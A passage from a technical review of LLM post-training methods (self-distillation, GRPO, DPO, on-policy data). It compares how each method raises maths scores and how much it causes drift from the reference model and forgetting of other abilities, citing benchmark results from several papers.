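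An individual correction can still be more probable than a typical sampled success. If the model always corrected a problem with its most common right solution, that text would be very likely, but the lack of variety would increase D_right. The limit means that corrections' closeness to the failed attempt is no evidence that they are close to the policy, but it doesn't show that they make bad training data.

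The direct test would compare the log-probabilities of corrections and sampled successes on the same problems, using only the problem as the prompt. Rao and colleagues don't report this, and their similarity score compares the two responses in a pair with each other. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026), a paper on self-distillation, distinguishes a model's own successful sample, which must have some probability under the current policy, from a fixed worked solution, which might not. A correction lies somewhere between the two.

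The closest evidence on training with access to the answer comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied a form of self-distillation. The model responds to the problem alone, and a teacher that also sees material such as a solution supplies a target for each token. They prove that a policy that fully matches the teacher's targets is at least as far from the original model as the closest policy with the same success rate. It is usually further, because the teacher may favour one way of reasoning or one format when many would have worked.

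Suppose the reference solves a problem 10% of the time with algebra and 10% of the time with a diagram. The smallest shift that raises success to 90% keeps the two methods equally common and moves the model 1.15 nats from the reference. Reaching 90% with algebra alone moves it 1.77 nats, which is 0.62 nats further for the same success rate.

In their experiments, self-distillation improved maths more than GRPO did, but damaged other abilities more. These are the scores after training on maths:

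| Benchmark | Before training | GRPO | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (maths) | 32.7 | 44.7 | 56.4 |
| Math500 (maths) | 73.9 | 76.8 | 84.3 |
| GPQA (science) | 62.9 | 62.8 | 58.7 |
| ZebraLogic (logic puzzles) | 81.6 | 80.8 | 74.5 |

When Wang and colleagues trained on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn, the self-distilled model's maths score fell back from 56.4 to 34.4, and its tool-use score ended at 9.9, down from 48.9 before any training. The model trained with GRPO finished above the original model in every category. Self-distillation also changed the weights and responses more than GRPO did. However, the two methods weren't compared at equal maths performance, so self-distillation may have drifted further partly because it learned more.

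They found that averaging the maths-trained weights with the original ones, which takes little compute, was a partial remedy. It raised the GPQA score from 58.7 to 62.3 and the ZebraLogic score from 74.5 to 76.4. A variant that kept only the strongest directions of the change raised ZebraLogic to 79.4 and still scored 50.2 on AIME. The same averaging could be applied to a DPO-trained model, though they didn't test that.

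Unlike self-distillation, PACE trains on complete corrections, filters them, contrasts them with failures and mixes them with natural pairs. But both methods teach a model to act as if it had seen the answer when it hasn't. The risk that the theorem identifies in arbitrary choices of method or format also applies to corrections.

### On-policy data and forgetting

Earlier work by Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, suggested that data from the current policy matters most when good responses are rare. They compared training methods on problems ranging from small artificial tasks to full-scale language models. When high-reward responses were unlikely under the reference, sampling from the current policy and lowering the probability of bad responses both helped. When such responses were already likely, supervised training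 on a fixed dataset could be enough. PACE generates its corrections for problems where high-reward responses are unlikely under the reference.

*RL's Razor* separated these two factors on a science question-answering task. It compared two reinforcement learning methods, one of which learns only from correct samples, with supervised fine-tuning and with SimPO, the DPO variant without a reference policy. Both reinforcement learning methods reached the same accuracy as the other two with a much smaller KL divergence. Rejecting wrong answers therefore doesn't explain why the model stayed close. However, the SimPO runs took their chosen responses from the supervised dataset and their rejected ones from an external model, so the experiment doesn't cover training against a model's own failures.

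*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also attributes the reduced forgetting in reinforcement learning to on-policy data rather than to the KL penalty. Supervised training only on samples from the original model did not prevent forgetting. Generating new samples at every epoch reduced it substantially, even though the samples were slightly out of date by the time the model trained on them. This suggests that iterative DPO, which also refreshes its data periodically, may also reduce forgetting, but the experiment used supervised training without rejected responses.

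On-policy rejected responses can also do harm when they are correct. Yamamoto and Kawahara first trained a model on new documents, then built pairs with a reference answer as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one. In about two-thirds of the pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed mainly in style. Standard DPO made these correct answers less likely and did not improve accuracy. A maths verifier prevents most such pairs, except when the stored answer is wrong.

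Distance may not explain forgetting completely. In a small experiment, *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) compared supervised fine-tuning with on-policy distillation, in which a teacher guides the model on its own samples. On a measure of how much the generated text had changed, the two models drifted almost equally far (0.01093 and 0.01092), but the supervised model kept only 83% of its earlier performance, while the distilled one kept 95%. A model trained with reinforcement learning drifted about as far (0.01098) and forgot almost nothing. This suggests that two models at the same distance can forget very different amounts, though it doesn't directly contradict *RL's Razor*, because the measure isn't the KL divergence.

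Drift from the reference model seems to have done little harm in the PACE experiments. Even the Llama model trained with eight samples kept its general abilities, although it had moved twice as far from the reference model as the one trained with PACE.
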